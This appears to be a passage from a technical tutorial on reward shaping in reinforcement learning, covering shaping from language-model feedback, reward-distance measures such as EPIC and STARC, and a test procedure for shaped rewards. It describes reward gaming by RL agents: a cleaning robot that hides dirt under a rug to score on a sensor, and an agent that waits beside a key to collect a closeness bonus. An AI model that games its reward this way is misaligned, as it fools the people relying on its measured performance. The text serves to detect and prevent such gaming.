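and 0 in any state that ends the task. It always stays below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the step into the goal still earns a positive reward.

The models' judgements were poor. Across seven robot tasks, they chose the right picture 48% to 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. One model chose the second picture in at least 80% of cases, regardless of content. Even so, agents with this shaping learned faster than agents with the sparse reward in all five main tasks. An earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the reward did about as well in two of those tasks but interfered with learning in the other three.

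The researchers also replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Clear gains began when 60% of the answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, agents learned slowly at first but still learned the task, as the invariance theorem predicts. Unreliable judgements are therefore much safer in a potential than in the reward itself.

This holds only if the formula is exact. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* uses a potential Φ(s, g) that depends on the current subgoal g, but its algorithm uses the old subgoal in both terms of the difference, even on a step that completes it. The terms then no longer cancel in the sum. With the distance potential in the corridor, picking up the key would earn 0.99 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, where the exact formula gives −0.89. The difference of 0.99 acts as a one-time bonus for the key. When the door is open, any such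 bonus above 0.076 makes a needless detour for the key worthwhile, so an agent whose planner still listed the key first would fetch it. The paper's numerical check did not reveal this because it used a three-state game without subgoals.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Researchers have also developed ways to compare two rewards without training an agent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the best known, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first rewrites each reward R in a standard form:

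C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, every term with Φ cancels, so potential-based shaping has no effect on C. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, scale or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites.

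To see what the number means, we can compare the corridor's task reward with three shaped versions of it, drawing each of the 20 states equally often:

| Added to the task reward | EPIC distance | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Route potential | 0 | Unchanged |
| Closeness bonus of weight 0.1 | 0.06 | Wait beside the key |
| One-time bonus of 1 for the key | 0.43 | Unchanged |

The harmful reward is much closer to the task reward by EPIC distance than the harmless bonus is. EPIC compares rewards one move at a time, and 0.09 is small next to a reward of 1. The comparison doesn't account for the agent being able to collect the 0.09 forever.

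*STARC* (2023) proves that this weakness is general, since no measure built like EPIC is *sound*. A measure is sound if a small distance between two rewards guarantees that an agent trained on one loses little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. STARC's own measures, which take account of how moves work in the game, are sound.

EPIC also draws its states independently, so it includes moves that can't happen, such as a jump from one end of the corridor to the other. A reward learned from data gives nearly meaningless values for such moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, a measure that uses a model of the game to stay near realistic moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with the related problem of having only a small sample of moves.

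EPIC is most practical here as a check for programming errors. If the shaping is meant to be potential-based, the EPIC distance between the shaped reward and the task reward should be zero. A nonzero distance could mean that the program ignores retreats, uses the wrong discount factor or mishandles a change of target. But EPIC doesn't detect errors at the end of an episode. In Grześ's example, a high potential at the worse of two goals makes the agent prefer that goal, but the distance is still zero.

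A simpler test that catches both kinds of error is to play random episodes to the end and add up the discounted shaping reward in each. Each total should be −Φ(s₀), which is 1 for the route potential from the usual start.

### A test procedure

A designer could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. Write the task reward and the shaping reward as separate functions, and don't change the task reward to help the agent learn.
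2. Before training, compute both returns for a few hand-written policies, such as finishing, waiting beside the key and stepping back and forth. Finishing should have the highest total.
3. Train agents with neither aid, with the distance reward alone, with the demonstrations alone and with both, using the same number of steps and at least ten runs of each.
4. Log the task return and the shaped return separately throughout, with the agent's own discount factor.
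5. Test the trained agents on the task reward alone, in levels that move the key and the goal, leave the door open or contain spare keys.
6. Count deaths, episodes that run out of time, needless pick-ups and repeated states.
7. Repeat the main comparison with another algorithm or discount factor before recommending the reward to anyone else.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows the value of steps 2 and 4. A cleaning robot was supposed to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward came from a sensor that also counted dirt hidden under a rug as clean. Over 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the real task, while an honest policy scored 23.9 and 3.6. These scores showed, before any training, that the sensor reward did not favor the honest policy. An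 agent trained on the sensor reward plus a potential-based distance reward then scored 23 on the sensor and delivered nothing. Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the reward it is added to, so it could not correct the sensor reward.

The same study illustrates step 3. Osei's second agent delivered two of the four pieces. Besides a penalty for hiding or abandoning dirt, it had demonstrations and 300 more episodes of training, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed without a run that leaves out one of these. In an earlier version, new experience had silently overwritten the demonstrations in memory, and the agent went back to delivering almost nothing, which suggests that the demonstrations mattered a great deal.

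A human recording gives a useful reference for step 4. The designer computes both discounted returns for the recording and compares them with the agent's in the same level:

| The agent compared with the recording | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Higher shaped return, lower task return | The shaping reward favours the wrong policy |
| Lower on both | Learning has stalled or needs more time |
| As good on both in training levels, worse on the task in new ones | The agent has learned a proxy |

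An agent that waits beside the key to collect the closeness bonus fits the first row, so more training won't help. The comparison is less reliable when the recording shows poor play, because an agent can then do better on both counts and still be far from the best policy.

Varying the layout in step 5 tests the reward as well as the agent. More than a third of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners, so testing only with adjacent corners would have missed the problem.

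The counts in step 6 reveal problems that the success rate doesn't show, such as needless detours. Repeated states are a simple sign of loops. In the corridor, an agent that steps back and forth revisits a state at almost every step, whereas the shortest solution never does. Checking that deaths are rare takes many episodes. If none of 100 test episodes ends in death, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.3% takes about 1,000 episodes without a death.
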